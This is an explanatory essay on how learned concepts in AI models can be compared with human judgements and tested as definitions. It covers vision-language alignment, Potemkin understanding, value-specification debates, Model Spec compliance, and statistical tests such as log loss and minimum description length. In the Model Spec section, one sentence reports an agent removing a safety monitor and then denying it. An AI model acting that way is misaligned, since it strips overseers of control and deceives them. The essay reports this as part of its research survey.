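They then compared the vectors with human judgements. In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that fits least with the other two. The model's choice is the concept left over after pairing the two most similar vectors. It matched people's choices 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people disagree with one another so often that the practical limit is about 68%. The model got a little over halfway from guessing to that limit, although it had only descriptions and the people had seen pictures.

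It did better at sorting objects into broad categories such as animals and food, where its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, compared with 78% for an older kind of word vector. Xu and colleagues also tested the model's ratings for 52 combinations of a category and a quality, such as the speed of animals. In 48 of them, the ratings had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the average human rating. The weakest result was for the age of clothing.

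The model performed worst where people had relied on colour or texture, possibly because texts contain too little information about them. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also have to infer colours, and that their knowledge of colour differs markedly from sighted people's.

### What pictures and captions add

A network that learns only from pictures has the opposite problem. It may give similar vectors to all photographs of dogs, but it has no word for them. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, tested whether the two kinds of model nevertheless arrange the world in similar ways. Their method works like this:

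1. Average a vision model's vectors for many pictures of one thing, such as lemons, and average a language model's vectors for the word "lemon" in many Wikipedia sentences.
2. Do the same for several thousand other things, and find the single rotation that best lines up the picture vectors with the word vectors.
3. Apply this rotation to the pictures of things held back from step 2, and see which of 79,059 words and phrases are closest.

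With the best pair of models, the right word was among the closest 100 for 64% of the new concepts, compared with less than 1% by chance. It was among the closest 10 for about a third and came first for about one in 20. Li and colleagues found that 100 neighbouring words roughly correspond to a broad class of meanings, so a picture of an unfamiliar animal would often end up near the right sort of word but seldom closest to its own name. Larger language models did better.

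A rotation can't change the distances between vectors, so this result means that some of the structure was already present in both sets of vectors. But the best vision model had learned from pictures with category labels, which may have helped. The strongest evidence comes from the vision models trained without labels, which scored lower.

Captions supply the names of concepts directly. In one common method, a network learns to give each picture a vector close to its own caption's vector and far from those of other captions. Someone can then check whether a new photograph's vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of an animal" or "a photo of a teapot", even though nobody labelled the training pictures for that purpose.

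People rarely mention in a caption what they think is obvious, such as that the dog in the photograph is alive. The picture alone may not show this either, since a sleeping man can look just like a dead one. Text fills some of these gaps, because people write about deaths that looked like sleep and about people who smiled while they were miserable. But neither pictures nor text can contain judgments that nobody has made, such as those about copied minds.

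### AligNet

Vision models that recognise objects well can still group them in ways that people find strange. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat because of superficial features such as background and texture.

Lampinen, Greff and their colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, tried to correct this with a method called AligNet. A dataset called THINGS already contained millions of human odd-one-out judgements, but they covered only a few thousand pictures. A large network trained directly on so few pictures fits them too closely and forgets much of what it knew. The researchers therefore proceeded in three steps:

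1. They took SigLIP, a vision model that had learned from captioned pictures, and kept its weights fixed. They trained only a small extra layer on the human judgements, and called the result the teacher.
2. They had the teacher judge millions of new sets of three, drawn from about a million other pictures. For each set it recorded how strongly it favoured each possible answer.
3. They trained other vision models, the students, to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

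Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested the student models on new human judgements of sets of three pictures. The pictures came from very different categories in the broad sets and from the same category in the fine sets. In the boundary sets, people had to notice where one category ended and another began. The table shows how often the models gave the answer that most people gave, and how much people agreed with one another.

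| Kind of set | Agreement between people | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The models improved most on the broad sets, where the worst model had done barely better than chance. A model's score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because the researchers compared the model with the majority answer, and individual people sometimes disagree with the majority.

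The models before AligNet also give a rough idea of how much captions help. DINOv2, which had learned without captions, did best on the broad sets. On the boundary sets, SigLIP scored 82%, but another model, trained to write captions, scored only 70%, while the best network trained on category labels scored 94%. The comparison is weak evidence because these models also differed in other ways, but it suggests that learning the names of things doesn't automatically lead a model to arrange them as people do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which learned from both text and pictures, roughly matched or slightly beat the better vision models, but did clearly worse than the students.

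People take longer over some sets, which is a sign that they are unsure. On the broad sets, the models' uncertainty was originally almost unrelated to how long people took, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18. After AligNet, the correlations were around 0.5. A definition that is supposed to identify borderline cases needs information about how unsure people are, which a yes-or-no label doesn't provide.

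The rearrangement also improved one network's concept of *animal*, moving lizards near other animals and away from some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the students also became better at learning a category from a single labelled picture.

However, these tests mainly measure similarity, and the students' answers about sponges showed that similarity doesn't settle whether something belongs to a category. A model could reproduce every odd-one-out choice and still draw the boundary of *animal* in the wrong place. LLaMA3-70B's 91% score on categories doesn't rule this out, because it concerns objects that people had already categorized.

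### Correct definitions and wrong verdicts

A language model that defines a concept correctly doesn't always apply it correctly. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

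Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test a person's understanding while covering only a tiny part of a subject, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions reveal the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if only a person who has understood the concept could answer all of them correctly. For people, giving a good definition is often enough to show understanding. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, they may pass the same exam without understanding it.

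The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers asked it to judge examples, write its own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The models failed 40% of the time at both writing and editing. They judged about 27% of the examples wrongly, while guessing would get half wrong. The researchers reported this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

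In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself on about a third of its examples, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so on fewer than 2%, so a language model can avoid most of these contradictions. The seven models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, and far more capable ones have replaced them, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't report failure rates for people on the same tasks.

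Most of these concepts are technical terms with accepted definitions, which makes them easier to define than *animal* or *person*. Anyone who asks a model to define *dead* should therefore compare the definition with how the model classifies many cases. If the two conflict, at least one is wrong, and it may be the definition, even if it reads well.

### Whether a model's verdicts are already a definition

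Barnett's 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* proposes using the verdicts directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described a difficult problem, which was to obtain a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett argues that GPT-4 had come close to supplying one:

1. In Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, the user failed to state all the judgements they would have made about the outcome.
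2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally does what people mean, even when they say something slightly different.
3. People could therefore describe an outcome to such a model, or soon show it a picture, and ask whether the outcome is good. A program could do the same.
4. The answers only need to be about as good as an ordinary person's, because the story asked for no more than the user's own judgements.

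Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes, only that people can now ask it which outcomes are good.

Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people approve of had never seemed hard for a superintelligence. He said the hard part is making the system prefer what people value, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get right. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need ball bearings, though they were never the main obstacle to building one. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim the essay hadn't made, since it had explicitly granted that a superintelligence would understand people.

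Rob Bensinger, also of the institute, had made a related point in his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Like Armstrong, he expected an AI to act on the goal its programmers wrote, even if it understood what they meant. Telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough wouldn't solve this, because the programmers would have to write that instruction in code too. Barnett thinks this supports the essay's reading of the old arguments. In Bensinger's account the AI faithfully pursues a faulty function, so a better function would have solved part of the problem. Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language so well so early.

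Soares raised a different objection, that the model had answered easy questions, such as whether to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. In Soares's view, the hard part is to single out concepts that are still worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursues them. Ordinary people can't do that directly either, so a model that matches them on everyday dilemmas hasn't shown that it can. Soares also thought that a powerful system guided by a model's idea of careful human reasoning would probably do worse than one guided by a careful human, because small flaws in the model's idea could grow into large differences in the conclusions.

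Barnett asked for a task that people could do but upcoming models couldn't. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what a superintelligent machine should do. Soares didn't expect those models to come up with an indirect method such as Christiano's simulated person. But the test would measure originality more than judgement, and Soares admitted that it was only loosely connected to the ability in question.

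Another participant compared Barnett's function to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That is also a very short program, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others pointed out that a person on the phone would be slow and would lack most of the context, while a model built into the system could use everything the system knows.

One commenter added that a better model makes every concept easier to point to, including the wrong ones. For example, a model that has learned *dead* has also learned *recorded as dead*, and in hospital files the two almost always apply to the same patients. Someone who uses examples from those files to pick out *dead* might get *recorded as dead* instead.

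Barnett is right that people can now call a function that gives sensible verdicts on described cases, which nobody could write in 2017. But the function is still a learned concept. People can read its answers and any reasons it gives, but those reasons may not match the calculation that produced the answers. It also needs its cases in words or pictures, so someone or something has to describe the world to it first. The replies about caring concern what an AI would do with a definition. Soares's objection also bears on whether the definition is right, because it concerns cases that nobody has asked about.

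### Sotala's earlier point

In 2015, Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* had already asked whether human values are harder to learn than other concepts. It responds to a paper by Richard Loosemore about a thought experiment in which an AI told to maximise happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore objected that such an AI would have to ignore a huge amount of context, and that an AI this bad at context would have failed much simpler requests long before, such as putting a red block on a green one.

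Sotala agreed, arguing that a system that can follow ordinary requests has already learned many complicated concepts, and that happiness is one more such concept. Sotala added that learning them might not be very hard, since a program trained only to judge whether English sentences were valid had picked up many regularities of the world as a side effect. Language models have since learned such regularities on a far larger scale.

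Sotala still thought that values might be somewhat harder to learn than most concepts, because a learner could agree with people on every example so far and then disagree on new ones. In one real case, a person with almost no emotional empathy had long believed that people cried deliberately to win sympathy. This person predicted people's behaviour well and was socially successful, even charismatic, despite having a badly wrong idea of pain. They discovered the mistake only when a partner was crying in their arms. A model that learns *happy* from texts and pictures could make the same kind of mistake, because it also learns from what people say and do.

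### Rules that a model has to interpret

Companies already rely on learned concepts to apply written rules. One example is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of the meaning of "harm" and "care" has to come from what the model has learned, because the spec doesn't reduce them to rules that a simple program could apply.

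*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec that warns against two mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people didn't foresee, but one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. The Spec therefore rejects acting on a prediction of what the user would decide after reflection, at least for decisions that belong to the user.

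Written examples can narrow the meaning of such words. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the previous version of the Spec, says that most examples pair a good response with a bad one, often for a borderline request. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good response writes the plan, and the bad one begins by asking the user to justify the company ethically. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution that needs rulings on particular cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, those examples add little to a definition, because it mainly needs examples for borderline cases.

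OpenAI expects better models to need fewer of some kinds of rules. For example, an earlier version of its rules told models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, which newer models do anyway. But the company argues that intelligence can't settle every question about how to be "helpful and safe", because people disagree about the values involved. A more capable model would still need guidance on whose idea of harm to use.

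A model can also depart from a rule it was supposed to follow. OpenAI tested its own models against the Spec and found that the later GPT-5 models had compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s per cent. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI still acknowledged in its October 2026 announcement that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. According to Constantin, the company had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. These reports don't show how often a model misread the text and how often it understood it but did something else.

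### One text, several readings

Researchers can isolate differences in how models interpret rules by asking several models to judge the same responses under the same rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes such a test with 5,000 responses and an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of the responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 37% and OpenAI's own o3 to 36%. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each verdict was yes or no, any two judges would have agreed, on average, on about 72% of the responses, close to the 73% that Clifford and colleagues found for interpreters of a written constitution.

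The researchers found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, and few from carelessness. One was over whether a response can be factual if it deliberately leaves out some of the information. In another, o3 objected to an educational answer about finance because it lacked a disclaimer. People could easily disagree about both.

The choice of judge also affects how well a model appears to follow rules. *SpecEval* (2025) compares several judges on rules by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and finds that two judges' scores for the same model under the same rules can differ by more than nine percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest, and both slightly favoured their own responses under their own company's rules. Swapping one company's rules for another's changed these patterns very little.

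Stronger models may make fewer careless mistakes, but they can't remove an ambiguity in the text. Their disagreements can help the writer find it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes stress tests in which each scenario set two values against each other. Strong disagreement between models, even models trained on the same rules, was a good predictor of a gap or contradiction in those rules. A writer could test a prose definition of *person* in the same way, by giving it to several models, collecting the cases on which they disagree, and adding a sentence or an example for each. Agreement would be less informative, because models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistake.

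### Three uses for a learned concept

A learned concept can help someone write an explicit definition, because a model can judge cases far faster than volunteers can. The author could ask the model about millions of described deaths, write rules that reproduce its answers, and consult it again wherever the rules fail. The definition would be readable if the rules were, but it would describe the model's concept of *dead*, which only approximates the human one.

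A learned concept can also supply test cases for a definition written in another way. Similarly, AligNet's teacher model supplied millions of judgements in place of people. It matched human choices 62% of the time, about five percentage points below the limit set by human disagreement, so the students could learn its mistakes. Asking people only about the cases on which two candidates disagree takes less human effort. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with a student and a comparison model that hadn't been trained with AligNet, and every participant agreed with the student more often.

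The remaining option is to give up on an explicit definition and let the model judge each case, as Barnett's proposal and the Model Spec both do. For colour photographs, this is also far more accurate than any code language models have written so far. But nobody can inspect the whole rule, and it can change when a company replaces its model, even if the written text stays the same. The new model may count slightly different things as "harm", and people will find out only from how it judges cases.

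## Testing a definition against what people say and write

Suppose a superintelligence has written a program that reads a description of someone's condition and estimates, as a number between 0 and 1, what share of people would call that person dead. Anyone who needs a yes-or-no answer can treat a number above 0.5 as a yes. The program is too long for anyone to read, so its users have to test it by comparing its output with what people say and write about death.

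### Counting errors

The simplest method is an agreement test, which compares the program's verdicts with human verdicts on cases that its author did not use:

1. Choose the population of cases, such as every patient in one country's hospitals last year, and the people whose verdicts count.
2. Once the author has handed over the program, draw cases at random from that population and write a description of each.
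3. Ask people whether each patient is dead, without showing them the program's answers or one another's.
4. Run the program on the same descriptions and count the disagreements.

The testers must draw the cases after the author hands over the program. An author who knew the cases in advance could store the right answers in a table, and the program would pass without containing a definition.

Even if the testers find no disagreement in 3,000 cases, the program may make occasional errors. If its error rate is p, the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n clean cases, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that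 a technique is safe because none of their patients has come to harm.

For 3,000 clean cases, the limit on the error rate is 0.1%. A single disagreement in the 3,000 cases would raise it to about 0.16%. At a limit of 0.1%, a program that people use a billion times could make up to a million errors. To lower the limit to one error in a billion uses, the testers would need three billion clean cases. At a minute per verdict, that is 50 million hours, or 25,000 years of full-time work.

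The limit applies to the population as a whole and can be much too low for a small group within it. Suppose only 30 of the 3,000 patients were on ventilators. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, points out that the rule also works for subgroups. The limit for the ventilator patients is 3/30, or 10%. Even after a clean test, the program could therefore be wrong about one in ten of them, and they are the patients for whom the definition matters most. The testers can fix this by sampling 3,000 ventilator patients separately, but they can't do the same for a group that nobody has thought of.

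The rule of three also leaves out what the testers knew beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend including it. Suppose the testers think at first that a program is equally likely to be one that never errs or one that errs once in 3,000 cases. The faulty program has a 37% chance of passing a test of 3,000 cases, so a clean result lowers the probability of a fault only from 50% to 27%. Winkler and colleagues also warn that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions. A hospital that treated the upper limit here, a million errors, as a forecast might reject a program more reliable than its doctors.

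### Mistakes in the human verdicts

Some disagreements will be the fault of the people. A volunteer might read "no pulse in the left foot" as "no pulse".

Such mistakes are common even in famous datasets. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe how seven trained annotators relabelled 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, the collection behind the 2012 contest. About 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing in any of the 1,000 categories. The original label was typically the search term used to find the picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 72.5% of the old labels and 77.6% of the new ones, though part of the gain may come from pictures that now have several acceptable answers.

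In an earlier study of difficult pictures, the annotators looked again at cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. About half the time, they accepted its answer or added it to their own.

Volkov and colleagues expected to settle the guidelines in advance, but had to revise them repeatedly because the annotators kept running into new questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror is a face. People who collect verdicts on *dead* will probably have to revise their question too, for instance to specify whether they mean legally dead.

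Even rare human mistakes can spoil a test of a very accurate program. If one human verdict in 1,000 is a mistake, a perfect program's answers will differ from about three verdicts in 3,000, and there is only a 5% chance of its matching all 3,000. A complete match would be a reason to suspect that the program's author had seen the verdicts.

An efficient way to find mistakes is to recheck suspicious cases. Philippov, Salman and colleagues did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) for a test in which a program picks the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. A panel of models flagged doubtful labels, three lexicographers reviewed them independently, and the researchers accepted a correction when two of the three agreed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no right answer. On the corrected test, the best model scored 95.6%, and the top three families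 of models were too close to rank. The researchers also had AI models relabel the texts that older programs learn from. Trained on the new labels, those programs improved by several points on tests that had not been relabelled, with no change to their design.

Testers who recheck only the disagreements will miss every case in which the person and the program made the same mistake, so they should also recheck a random sample of the agreements.

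The lexicographers often disagreed on the hardest items, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.537 out of 1. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, the experts agreed more often and the models became more accurate. The original dictionary apparently drew some distinctions that even experts can't apply consistently. For the same reason, people couldn't check a definition of *dead* that gives the exact second of death, even if they all agree on the day.

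### Scoring a definition when people disagree

People will still disagree on some cases after the testers have corrected every slip. Suppose that 80% of people would call a certain ventilator patient dead. A program that answers yes matches a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, and no program can do better on this case. Two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so a program can agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

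If a tenth of all cases are split like this and people are unanimous about the rest, the best expected score on the whole test is 98%. If the test is large and a different person judges each case, a program that scores 99% has probably had access to the answers.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* takes the view that such a split isn't noise. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when people's uncertainty is genuine, the distribution of their answers is the truth that a model should learn. To test whether a program gets that distribution right, testers can use a penalty called log loss. If the program returned q and a person answers yes, the penalty is −log₂ q bits, and if the person answers no, it is −log₂(1 − q). When a share p of people answer yes, the expected penalty is

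H(p) + D(p‖q), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

H is the entropy of the human verdicts. It measures how divided people are, and every program has to pay it. D is the divergence of the program from the human verdicts. It is zero only if q equals p, so it measures the program's own error. For the patient whom 80% of people call dead, the penalties are:

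| Program's number | Entropy | Divergence | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 bits |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.85 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.34 bits |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.92 bits |

The first three programs would get the same score on a yes-or-no test. Log loss scores them differently, and penalises the overconfident 0.99 much more than the underconfident 0.60. A program that returned exactly 1 would receive an infinite penalty if even one person answered no.

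*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) uses entropy differently. It compares the entropy of people's votes on a picture with the entropy of a model's probabilities, which can show whether the model is unsure about the same pictures as people. This comparison can't replace log loss, because a program that returned 0.20 for the ventilator patient instead of 0.80 would be wrong but have the same entropy.

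One verdict per case is enough to find out which of two programs is better, because the entropy of people's verdicts adds the same amount to both programs' scores and cancels out in the comparison. To learn how far the better program is from perfect, testers have to estimate that entropy, which takes many people per case. With only two people, a case with an 80/20 split looks unanimous 68% of the time and evenly split the rest. The average estimate of its entropy would be 0.32 bits instead of 0.72, and the testers would wrongly attribute the other 0.40 bits to errors in the program.

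For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected about 50 people's verdicts on each picture in a standard test set. The image classifiers of the time didn't show the same uncertainty as people until the researchers trained them on these verdicts. The training also made the classifiers better at classifying unfamiliar pictures.

Collecting fifty verdicts per case is expensive. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) reduces the number needed by asking each person for probabilities instead of a single label. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people can answer "unsure", which one scoring method counts as half a yes. The resulting averages, like Dong and colleagues' ambiguity score, can hide whether people hesitated or disagreed with each other,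 so testers should keep the individual answers.

### Predicting how people use the word

Testers can use the vast number of sentences people have already written about death, without questioning anyone. They could collect passages and captions that describe someone's condition and then call the person "dead" or "alive". They would blank out that word, have the program judge each description, and measure how much its verdicts help in guessing the missing word.

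Suppose the missing word is "dead" in 30% of 10,000 passages. Someone who knows only this percentage has an average log loss of 0.88 bits per passage. If the program's verdicts reduce this to 0.20 bits, the program contains information about how people use the word.

But a program could also achieve a low loss by storing the answers. One protection is to use new passages, and another is to count the length of the program. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains this second idea, called minimum description length. The best hypothesis H about some data D is the one with the smallest L(H) + L(D|H), which is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data when the hypothesis helps to encode them. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so the second term is simply the total log loss. For the 10,000 passages, it might work out like this:

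| Method | Length of definition | Length of answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition, only the 30% rate | about 0 | 8,813 bits | 8,813 bits |
| A short definition | 5,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 7,000 bits |
| A list of all the answers | 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 bits |

The list predicts every word perfectly but saves no bits. A long definition can still be worthwhile if there is enough text. A one-megabyte definition (8 million bits) that saves 0.68 bits per passage would make up for its length after about 12 million passages. But few of those passages would be about people on ventilators, so even a correct rule for such patients might never save as many bits as it takes up.

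An author might also leave some settings open, such as how many minutes a heart must have stopped, and choose them after seeing the data. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses a formula that penalizes this flexibility. The formula finds the highest probability that any choice of settings would give each possible set of answers, then adds up these probabilities. The penalty is the base-2 logarithm of the sum. If the settings could fit every possible set of 10,000 yes-or-no answers perfectly, the sum would be 2^10,000 and the penalty would be 10,000 bits. Fitting the passages would then be no evidence for the definition, because it could have fit any answers.

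A program's length depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for *dead*, the definition is one word long. Testers therefore have to choose the language before they see the definition. If the program calls a trained model, they must also count the model's weights in the program's length.

Texts are also an imperfect record of the concept. Like captions, they often don't mention that someone is alive, because it is obvious, and many writers prefer "passed away" to "dead". A program can therefore be right about who is dead and still predict poorly what people write. To reduce this problem, testers can combine each candidate definition with the same model of how people write, so that only the definition varies. That model should be fairly weak, because a strong language model already predicts the word "dead" so well that even a perfect definition might hardly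 improve its predictions.

### Armstrong's test of symbol grounding

Writers can be wrong about who is dead, and a program that predicts their words well will reproduce their mistakes. Armstrong's essay *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* suggests comparing a variable inside a system with the world itself. The essay addresses the symbol grounding problem, the philosophical question of how a symbol comes to stand for a real thing. Armstrong defines an internal variable X as a symbol for a feature x of the world, within a set of environments E, if knowing X lets one predict x well in E.

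One way to measure this is mutual information, I(X, x) = H(x) − H(x|X), which is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about x.

Suppose a hospital program has a variable called "dead" that switches on when a heart monitor shows a flat line, and that 10% of the patients on a ward are dead. The uncertainty about whether a given patient is dead is then 0.47 bits. If the monitor is flat for all the dead patients and nobody else, the variable removes all 0.47 bits. On another ward, 10% of patients are also dead, but loose cables produce a flat line for another 10%, who are alive. Half of the patients with flat lines are alive, so the variable removes only 0.27 bits, which is its mutual information with death. On both wards, the variable perfectly tracks whether the monitor detects a heartbeat, so "no signal" would be a better name than "dead".

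The choice of environments matters because two features may always occur together if the set is narrow. In one of Armstrong's examples, a network learns from pictures of black cats and white dogs. Within those pictures, its output works equally well as a symbol for "cat" or for "black". Only a picture of a white cat or a black dog could show which label fits better.

Armstrong's follow-up, *Syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, compares several ways to detect an intruder in a greenhouse. An alarm on the door fails if someone climbs through a window. A heat camera fails if the intruder sprays paint on the lens, and a bear may set it off. A human guard is harder to fool, and a superintelligent robot would be harder still. Armstrong concludes that none of them can be right in every possible environment, so symbols are grounded to varying degrees but never perfectly.

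To run this test, someone has to find out the value of x without relying on the program. A nurse can easily do this when the cable is loose by feeling for a pulse, but no one can do it for a brain-dead patient whose hypothalamus still works, because people disagree about what x is. Armstrong advises checking that a feature is well defined in an environment before concluding that a system fails to understand it there.

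The testers also have to choose x before they look at X. Otherwise they could always construct a feature that matches the variable, such as "being a patient on this list", where the list names everyone for whom the variable switched on. Minimum description length also rules this out, because the list is as long as the data it explains.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay objected that the test assumes what it is supposed to explain. The commenter argued that people understand what a cup is by using one, long before they have a word for it, so a theory of grounding shouldn't start with ready-made variables. Researchers also disagree about whether language models have grounded symbols. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that they get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on connections people have already made between words and things.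 *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that grounding can emerge during training, mostly in the middle layers, where some components gather information about the surroundings that helps the model predict the next word.

People can test an explicit definition without settling this dispute. If a variable tracks death in the situations where people will use the program, it is useful to them regardless of how it came to do so.

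### Replacing a concept with its description

A superintelligence might already have a learned concept of death and offer a written description of it. People would then want to know whether the description matches the concept.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They recommend giving machine concepts new names, because a familiar name encourages people to assume the concept matches their own. For example, researchers found a unit in a network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron", although what it tracked probably differed from what people mean by sentiment. By the same reasoning, testers might call the superintelligence's concept "dax" until they have established that it means *dead*.

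In a later study, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested whether a model can describe a concept it has learned from examples. They used Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

1. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary and gave it the vector of an unrelated word, such as "single".
2. They trained the model on 2,100 requests that ended by asking for an answer of the kind the new word named, each paired with a suitable response. For one concept, all the responses flattered the user. Only the new word's vector could change during training.
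3. They asked the model what the new word meant, either by requesting synonyms or with a questionnaire of twelve questions. A larger model condensed the questionnaire answers into one description.
4. They replaced the new word with the description in 100 new requests and checked whether the model still behaved in the same way. They call this step plug-in evaluation.

The researchers scored each result by how far it moved the model from its normal behaviour (0%) to that of the training examples (100%). Averaged over seven concepts, the new words scored 92%, the long descriptions 83% and the first synonyms 25%. For one concept, frequent use of the word "like", the new word scored 103% but its description scored only 32%.

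Some descriptions worked on the model but would mislead a person. After learning a word for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 43 sentences to 16. The word also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description captures the concept either. The long description for wrong answers scored 127%, higher than the new word, but it called for random words or strings of characters, or for unhelpful and brief responses. Such responses are wrong, but they match the concept poorly because wrong answers also include confident, well-written falsehoods.

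Testers could apply this method to *dead* by giving the description to an interpreter that had no part in writing it and having that interpreter judge new cases. The description must not contain "dead", "deceased" or similar words, because the interpreter would then use its own concept and ignore the rest. Some of the interpreters should be people, because a synonym that only machines understand would not help them. People can learn at least some machine concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite an experiment in which researchers extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

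Nobody knows yet how far models can describe what they have learned. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of this research, says that it is unclear when this works, and that it may work less well for concepts less closely tied to particular words. *Dead* may be such a concept, because a description of a death need not contain any typical words.

### Cost and the errors each method detects

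The table assumes that a person needs a minute for each verdict.

| Method | Human time | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agreement on 3,000 cases | 50 hours | Wrong verdicts on common kinds of case | Errors in small groups, and mistakes that people share |
| Log loss with 50 people per case | 2,500 hours | Too much or too little certainty about borderline cases | The same |
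| Predicting words in texts | Very little | Stored answers, useless rules, and small errors that add up over millions of passages | Errors in cases that people seldom write about |
| Replacing a concept with its description | Very little with models as interpreters, 50 hours for 3,000 verdicts from people | Descriptions that read well but don't produce the right verdicts | Descriptions that produce the right verdicts for the wrong reasons |

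Armstrong's test takes more work when the truth is harder to find out by other means. A nurse can feel for a pulse in a minute, while a reliable answer about brain function may take a team of doctors several hours. But the test can detect mistakes that the volunteers and the writers share.

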